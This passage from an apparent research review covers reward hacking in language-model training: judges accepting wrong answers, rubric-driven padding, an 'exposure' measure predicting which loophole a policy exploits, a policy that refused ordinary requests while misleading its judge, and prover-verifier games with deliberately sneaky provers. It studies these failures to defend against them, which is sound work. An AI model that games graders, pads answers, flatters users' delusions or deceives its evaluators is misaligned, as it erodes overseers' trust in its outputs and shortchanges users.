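The coarse, outdated and judge verifiers did little or no harm. Their scores were often wrong, but they usually ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on how outputs compare within a group. The judge's scores were too high at the start of training, so the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. The judge's low selection error correctly predicted that the model would not, though this was a single run. One of the two coarse runs did slightly more damage than the researchers had predicted.

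#### How well the audit predicts damage

For these runs, the loss of true reward relative to exact training was roughly

loss ≈ k × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

with k = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss of 0.16. Arunkumar and colleagues explain the difference between the two constants by what the model can gain. An optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes the signal by marking down good work.

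They fitted the formula after the runs, and its constants did not hold in a second implementation, which used different software and also varied the model, its starting skill and the numerical precision. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs of that replication, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. The size of the trainable component, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the gap. For a given selection error, optimistic verifiers again did more damage, by an estimated factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 originally, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

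One planned prediction about skill did hold. The sufficiency verifier did almost no damage to a Phi model that started with a true reward of about 0.67, but when more preliminary training raised the starting reward to 0.76, the drop in true reward grew to 0.087. A model may need some competence at a task before it can exploit the verifier.

Even a perfectly computed score can fail to reveal padding if its formula gives completeness enough weight. When the researchers tested the models on five real sets of access rules, the padded explanations got the highest average score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact reward, though the differences were within the margin of error. The padded explanations cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, and this made up for their low precision. The study measured only which features the explanations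 cited, not whether people understood them better.

### Rubrics that reward coverage

Padding is easier to see when responses can be longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the medical study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also trained models on science questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge considered met. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

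Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members considered unmet. In science, this share rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge, a smaller rise than in medicine. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

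The two models diverged in the same way on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained against the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained against the strong judge reached 0.316 by the end.

A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of failure:

- In 36.0% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them.
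- In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied, or had stated without a required explanation.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of each judge's total. In the second kind, the judges themselves filled in gaps that the rubric required the response to fill, so a brief mention of a topic could earn full credit. This is the reverse of a proof grader's problem with omitted steps.

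#### A signal for when to stop

The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it didn't show that the policy had stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those responses without the rubric, and subtract the average with the rubric. The result is normally negative, and moves towards zero as the policy learns to produce the same responses without the rubric as it would with the rubric.

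Within each of the four main runs, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training without running a panel. But it only measures closeness to what the policy would write with the rubric, so it can't detect whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

#### Judges with and without the rubric

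The model trained against the strong judge in medicine had that problem. With the rubric, the panel preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models mostly preferred the original, and rated the two as follows on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
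| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Under the weak judge they grew even more, to 4.1 times their original length.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of writing, made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

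Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and make more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many criteria a response met, which suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims rather than from each claim being less reliable. Readers still have more false statements to find, in more text.

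The judges' instructions may have widened the split. Without the rubric, they had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model. The researchers did not ask doctors or patients to compare the responses.

The split was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where physicians wrote the rubrics and avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating without the rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. But the same trained model produced both sets of responses, so the comparison can't show whether training on more balanced rubrics would prevent the padding. Mahmoud and colleagues propose testing that by changing the rubric weights or adding criteria that penalise specific faults.

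## When the verifier accepts wrong answers: which flaw a model comes to exploit

Judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, such as a stray symbol, an opening phrase with nothing after it, or a bare claim to be correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which responses like these fooled one 70-billion-parameter judge 81% of the time on average, and a reasoning model from OpenAI 6% of the time.

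A judge can have many such flaws, but a policy usually exploits only one or two of them in a given training run. If developers knew in advance which ones, they could fix them before training.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the answer depends on the policy as well as the judge. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure:

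exposure = rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern × judge's false-acceptance rate for it

Multiplying by the number of responses per training step gives how many times the pattern earns a reward per step. All exposures below are in that unit.

Suppose the policy produces 256 responses per step. Pattern A makes up 3% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns 256 × 0.03 × 0.6 ≈ 4.6 rewards per step. Pattern B makes up 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. A is rewarded twice as often, and each reward makes it more common. Someone who tested only the judge would miss this and expect the policy to exploit B.

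### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The model almost never produced the 14 patterns they studied on its own, so they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of these with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, with a different share in each of three versions of the model. This changed how often the model produced a pattern without changing how readily a judge accepted it.

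Before the main training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems, and how often each pattern appeared in 4,000 samples from the policy. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge as the only reward and no drift penalty. A separate answer checker, which gave no reward, recorded which outputs were correct. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that used it and were wrongly accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

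Of the 36 main runs, 33 had planted patterns and three did not. The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-acceptance rate in six, and the highest production rate in two. In five of the 12, that pattern had neither the highest false-acceptance rate nor the highest production rate.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-acceptance rate at the easier task of separating patterns that the policy exploited from those it didn't. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of pairs, and a higher false-acceptance rate in 93.7%. Using the judge's lower accuracy on ordinary answers as the warning sign gave the right order in only 37.9% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

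In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. Above that level, the first exploitation began at roughly

log(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

so doubling the exposure halves the wait. In the example, pattern A would take off at around step 58. Pattern B on its own would take until about step 119.

Planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, far more than a developer would likely leave in by accident. The researchers therefore ran six more with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In one of these runs, the policy produced the first pattern 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. For the second pattern, the rates were 0.6% and 90%. Their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4. The first pattern took off at step 60, within the predicted window of 44 to 153.

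Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in all six of these runs, and the researchers had recorded each prediction in advance. Predictions based on the false-acceptance rate alone were wrong in four runs, and those based on the production rate alone were wrong in the other two.

#### Blocking a flaw

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-acceptance rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more often than the policy's ordinary outputs (26%), so the policy could gain little reward by producing it.

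In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally come to exploit. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Fixing one flaw at a time therefore helps little if the judge has several that the policy can find.

#### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts only the first pattern to take off. In six runs a second pattern followed, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first. Early in training, the average acceptance rate in a group is close to that of ordinary answers, so pattern A, accepted 60% of the time, and pattern B, accepted 90% of the time, both do better than average. Once A fills most of the group, the average approaches 60%. B remains above that average, so it can displace A if the policy still produces it. In one run, a pattern with a starting exposure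 of just 0.89 took off 20 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end.

Egashira and colleagues independently reached a similar result by making their arithmetic checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the resulting loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the word appeared at the start and how large an advantage it brought. When the checker rewarded the word only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

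The choice of word also affected the damage. With a polite opening word, the model added it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, though accuracy stalled at 64.3%. With the name of a programming language, the model began writing code and making up the results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. Exposure measures only how fast a pattern earns rewards, so it can't be used to predict how much damage the pattern will do.

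### Why hard prompts matter

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy came to exploit patterns only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. It never did so on easy problems, which the original model solved five to seven times, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the problem set. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited a pattern in the run on hard problems but not in the run on easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

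The likely cause is that GRPO reinforces rare passes most strongly. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, an accepted output scores 1 − q above the mean. This implementation divides the sum of squared deviations, 8q(1 − q), by 7 rather than 8, so the advantage of an accepted output is

advantage = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

| Accepted outputs in a group of eight | Advantage of each |
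|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.35 |

On a hard prompt, a wrong answer that passes is often the only accepted output in its group, so it gets an advantage of about 2.5. On an easy prompt, it may be accepted alongside six correct answers and get an advantage of only 0.35. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. Each accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

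Rejected attempts count too. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, its average advantage is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For pattern A, with f = 0.6, this quantity is 0.96 when the judge accepts 21% of a group and −0.10 when it accepts 65%, so training would slightly discourage the pattern on easy problems. Weighting the quantity by the production rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 99.3% of pairs. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

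Programming experiments suggest the same mechanism. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems whose tests had known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of all outputs used the loophole. Onset came earlier when training followed the common practice of moving from easy problems to hard ones. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct programs are too rare to outweigh an exploit the policy has already found.

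Exploitation also began earlier with larger groups, because they are more likely to contain a rare exploit. If the policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 outputs, a group of 16 outputs has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

Deng and colleagues also found that models that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset. The starting rate alone is therefore not enough to predict when onset will occur if other parts of the training recipe change. Lyu and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that shared one recipe.

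### Flaws nobody planted

The main limit of the exposure experiments is that exploitation never arose without planting. Lyu and colleagues' three runs without planting showed none in 300 steps. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the total exposure would be below 0.03, about a seventieth of the lowest exposure for any pattern that took off first.

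This doesn't show that long runs are safe. If the timing formula held that far outside its data, an exposure of 0.028 would lead to exploitation after about 11,000 steps, close to the 10,400 steps for which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. But the experiments covered only one small model and 14 known patterns, and they don't show how such patterns arise naturally.

Other policies have found flaws that researchers did not plant. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs against an accept-or-reject judge collapsed within about 170 steps on competition mathematics, mostly into empty responses. In another study, 94% of a policy's outputs shrank to the same short opening phrase. Su's formatting exploit also arose without being planted, but in only one of 16 runs.

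Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in an ordinary judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set layout or self-praise. They tried four features on two sets of tasks. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. The researchers suspect that it didn't in the other two because the feature was rare in those tasks.

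Exploitation began earlier for features that tended to appear in good responses. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful responses, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 478. One explanation is that training reinforces a feature along with the good work it accompanies, so the model produces it more often before the bonus has much effect. This pattern is only suggestive because it is based on six runs.

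### Judges that reason before they score

A natural response to these problems is to use a judge that reasons before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general user requests, which have no answer key. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large model stood in for people. This "gold" judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen judges to match its scores.

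Some of these judges gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges wrote an analysis first. They had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before a round of reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It also shows how the gold judge rated the policies trained with the smaller judge.

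| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning on average |
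| 4 billion, full reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, full reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on the test set poorly predicted what happened in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies trained against the larger judge ended up with near-perfect scores from it and low scores from the gold judge. Larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak gold-judge score and delayed its decline, but neither they nor a drift penalty prevented it.

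The reasoning judges had only seemed to solve the problem, as the researchers found when they read the outputs. In the case they examined most closely, a Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusal with text that misled the judge about what the task required and how good the response was. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected did this. Across the policies, the gold judge's ratings had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which fits the discovery of an exploit better than steady improvement.

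Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but it still gave the outputs high scores. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which compares responses on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A version trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

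The trick may have transferred because the small judge inherited the gold judge's weaknesses when it learned to imitate its reasoning. Any exploit that worked on the small judge would then tend to work on the gold judge. The judges that learned to reason without imitation fit this explanation, because the exploits they encouraged did not mislead the gold judge. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so it may share some of the same weaknesses. The experiment therefore can't show how well the trick would work on judges from other developers.

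A developer who checked the policy with a stronger model would have seen its ratings fall during training with the non-reasoning judges, and could have stopped training. With the reasoning judges, the same check would have shown the ratings continuing to rise, and people discovered the exploit by reading the outputs.

### Would a better verifier solve the problem?

Better verifiers help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science runs, overall quality, rated without the rubric, fell by 1.65 points on a seven-point scale under the weak judge and by 0.31 under the strong one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rules to training with language-model verifiers and found that a strong language-model verifier is most useful when answers are hard to check. xVerify, a small model built to compare answers, accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of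 problems, and no policy trained against it learned to exploit any of them.

But a more accurate judge doesn't always have this resistance. Lyu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to verify answers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the acceptance rate for one of the 14 patterns from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Huang and colleagues had already found that the fine-tuned model was exploited and the original was not. A judge can do well on a test set of ordinary answers and still have a serious flaw, because the set contains few of the strange outputs that training can produce.

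Size is also an unreliable guide. xVerify has half a billion parameters, the fewest of the seven judges. The largest, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2026, was almost as strict as xVerify on 13 of the patterns but accepted the remaining one on 85% of problems. A related 27-billion-parameter model accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. These gaps differ from model to model, so a developer has to test for them.

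Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers like xVerify that return a verdict directly, because they found them much harder to exploit than verifiers that write out an analysis. Liu and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference. A judge with an answer key only has to compare two short answers, and a long analysis gives it more chances to make a mistake. A judge of open-ended writing has to work out what a good response would be, and a score given without reasoning may depend more on surface features.

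Better verifiers also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy, for about 120 hours per run. Adding judges may protect less than it seems to, because judges make many of the same mistakes. One study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that nine leading models provided only about as much independent evidence as two would. A better judge also can't make up for an incomplete rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues' padded answers showed.

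Liu and colleagues conclude that judges probably need to change during training, for example through updated instructions or training on the outputs that fool them. Prover-verifier games build in this idea from the start. Until judges change in this way, it makes more sense to choose a verifier for its ability to reject the particular wrong answers a policy is likely to produce than for its average accuracy.

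### Auditing a judge before training

Developers can use exposure to measure that resistance. They can test how often the judge accepts each known pattern on a few hundred problems, sample the starting policy to see how often it produces the pattern, and multiply the two rates. Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples were about 5% of the outputs in one training run. A pattern missing from all of them would have an exposure of at most 0.19 with 95% confidence, well below the level at which exploitation began in their runs. Developers would need to measure that threshold again for another model, group size or learning rate.

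Arunkumar and colleagues' audit combines the verifier's selection error with a short pilot run to predict what kind of failure training will produce. SimHack predicts when hacking will begin. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to make forecasts for eight untried training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of each recipe. When they used it to choose the order of training problems, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. But SimHack needs example runs in which a program has already identified the hacks.

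Neither an exposure audit nor SimHack can find a flaw that nobody has thought to look for. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) offers a way to search for one. The model's parameters stay fixed while a second model repeatedly rewrites the first model's instructions to raise the reward. If the reward has a loophole, the highest-scoring instructions often describe it in plain language. In one test, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, and the instructions spelled out that strategy. A developer can then repair the reward before training starts. The search also takes fewer calls to the model than reinforcement learning, which needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many to finish.

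The method may miss some exploits, since in two of the three test environments no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The instructions may also omit a bad habit the model already has, because the model shows it without being told to. The models that wrote the instructions seemed reluctant to propose exploits until Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for them. All the exploits in the study were simple enough to carry out without reasoning.

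An audit before training also describes only the starting policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. As a policy improves during training, the verifier may become worse at catching its wrong answers. The later takeovers reported by Lyu and colleagues also show that the leading exploit can change within a few dozen steps. Repeating the audit on the current policy would catch some of these changes, but only for patterns already on the list.

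## Prover-verifier games: using a weak verifier to make solutions checkable

A prover-verifier game makes the search for new wrong answers part of training, instead of relying on a list of known patterns. A prover model writes solutions, and a smaller verifier model scores them. On some attempts, the prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier then trains on those solutions.

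Developers make this verifier weak on purpose, hoping that a solution a small model can check will also be easier for people to check.

### The original game

In complexity theory, an interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful but untrusted prover and a trusted verifier with little computing power. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a way to train neural networks. In the game, the prover sends one message about a yes-or-no question, and the verifier answers the question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded for getting a "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. The two models therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

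Training succeeds if the verifier ends up with two properties:

- completeness: some prover can always convince it when the true answer is yes
- soundness: no prover can convince it when the true answer is no

A verifier is complete if it accepts every correct solution and sound if it rejects every incorrect one. A verifier that always answers "no" is sound but useless, because it rejects the correct solutions too.

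Anil and colleagues found that the outcome depends on which model commits to its strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any information about the true answer in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending none. If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can choose to always say yes or always say no, whichever suits that question, without needing the message. If both commit at once, the desired outcome is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message, because neither model can start a useful protocol alone.

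These problems disappear when the verifier commits to a rule first, without seeing the question, and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the rule accepts a bad argument, the prover will use that argument, so the verifier does best with one that accepts no bad arguments. The paper proves that every equilibrium of this version is complete and sound. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither model can improve on, given that the prover always responds to the verifier.

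One of the paper's experiments used small grids of red and blue squares, each containing one plus sign, and asked whether the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover to tell it where. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus if it was blue. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

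The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier's precision was 1.0 in this test and 0.99 in a second, where an optimiser adjusted the messages directly. A verifier trained with an always cooperative prover scored 0 on both. Accuracy during training can hide such a weakness, because a verifier may do well without checking anything if it detects a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the prover's messages that happens to accompany wrong answers.

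Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the theoretical guarantee depends on restricting both models' strategies. For example, the prover must always send the same message for the same question, whereas language models usually vary their outputs at random. They prove that without these restrictions, some problems have a valid protocol, but an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one.

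Hammond and Adam-Day propose letting the verifier query the prover over several turns. For example, a verifier can test whether two networks of points have the same structure by picking a point in one and querying the prover for its match in the other. They also tested their protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The two best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain may come from how the lone verifier was trained, since its accuracy rose considerably under a revised training scheme.

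### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to solutions that people might read. The work dates from 2024 and used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. The prover has to find the answer as well as argue for it, and the verifier judges the solution instead of answering the question. The two properties change accordingly:

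- completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it
- soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same model family could write

One model plays both the helpful and the sneaky role, and its prompt determines which. It earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt is an instruction to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, without pointing it out.

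Because neural networks can't be expected to meet either definition fully, the researchers measured how often the helpful prover was right, how often the verifier recognised its correct solutions, and how well the verifier resisted a limited set of attacks.

### A round of training

The researchers enlarged a standard set of school problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and split the result in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Every problem had a known answer, which a program compared with the final line of each solution. Each round then went as follows:

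1. For each problem in the verifier's half, collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Each earlier round contributes the same share, and each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Round 0 uses only the starting prover.
2. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, with essentially the same formula that developers use to fit reward models.
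3. Train the prover on its own half of the problems, with a role chosen at random each time and a reward that combines the verifier's score with correctness.
4. In the main runs, stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the mixture of solutions changes. Balancing the mixture prevents the verifier from doing well by guessing the more common verdict. Keeping solutions from every round makes it harder for the prover to reuse an old trick. The prover then has to explore a different strategy, as OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains.

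The reward that worked best, called signed relative convincingness, compares each solution's verifier score with the batch average. A solution that scores at or below the average gets −1. A solution that scores above it gets the difference as its reward if its correctness fits the prover's role, and the negative of that difference if it doesn't.

An alternative reward, correctness-gated convincingness, equals the solution's verifier score if its correctness fits the prover's role and −2 otherwise. The invented example below applies both rewards to the same four solutions, whose average verifier score is 0.5.

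| Solution | Verifier score | Relative reward, helpful | Relative reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: incorrect | 2 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2 | +2 |
| B: correct | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −2 |
| C: correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| D: incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The relative reward gives a helpful prover no more for solution C than for D, although C is correct. A correct solution is rewarded only if the verifier also rates it as convincing. The helpful role therefore encourages accommodation, while the sneaky role is designed to produce exploitation that the verifier can learn from.

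### The theorem and its assumptions

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. It is simple to show that completeness and soundness imply equilibrium. If both properties hold, the verifier makes no errors, the helpful prover already earns the maximum, and the sneaky prover can't find a wrong solution that scores above zero, so none of the three can gain by changing strategy.

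For the other direction, suppose the models are at an equilibrium but one of the properties fails. If the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier rejects a correct solution from the helpful prover, it isn't error-free. If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by using it. Each case contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

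The argument relies on conditions that don't hold in practice. It assumes that a prover can follow any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, but a language model can follow only some of these rules, and its output for the same problem varies. It also assumes that an error-free verifier is available, but a model chosen for its weakness may not be error-free. Even if an equilibrium exists, alternating rounds of training may not find it.

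The relative reward also violates one of the theorem's conditions, that any solution fitting its role must earn more than any solution that doesn't. The sneaky role requires an incorrect solution, but in the table's sneaky column, the correct solution B earns −0.5 while the incorrect solution D earns −1. The researchers chose this to prioritize convincingness over correctness. So the theorem explains the game's design, but the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

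### Results on school mathematics

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone. Its accuracy rose well above the starting model's, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. Eventually they hit the length limit, and accuracy dropped sharply. The loss of clear writing is a case of neglect, since a program that checks only the final answer can't detect it.

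To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. People judged the starting model's solutions reliably. They were slower and less accurate with solutions the model wrote after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of correctness-only training. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

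The time limit makes these results harder to interpret. The instructions warned participants that they might not be able to read everything, so a long solution could cause errors even if every line was clear. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of length and confusing writing, and readers with more time might have made fewer errors.

Checkability training, the researchers' name for their version of the game, avoided this decline. The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, and people judged its solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and its accuracy had risen about half as much as with correctness-only training.

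OpenAI's examples show how the writing changed. In one problem, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem asks for the father's age. The starting model wrote just two short calculations. After five rounds, the prover named each quantity and restated the relevant fact from the problem before calculating. The new solution is longer but easier to compare with the question line by line.

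The main human study had 75 participants and 15,983 judgments. The researchers mixed solutions from different stages of training and balanced correct and incorrect ones for each participant. They dropped four participants whose answers were no better than chance. They also dropped problems on which 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round. The findings therefore apply to problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

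#### How weak the verifier should be

The game worked similarly with verifiers whose pre-training compute was between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's. With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover wrote repeatedly that it would introduce useful notation, then concluded that "he" had paid 385 dollars.

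Training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate provers, but their solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small model may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They acknowledge that better training settings might have made either extreme work. The human ratings for the equal-sized verifier come from an earlier pilot study with design flaws. Ten people took part and had one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could look like an effect of training.

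#### Harder to fool, and subtler flaws

Within each round, the prover's solutions became steadily more convincing in both roles. As the rounds progressed, the sneaky prover needed more steps to catch up with the helpful one. This slowdown could have been a side effect of using one set of weights for both roles, so the researchers also trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role.

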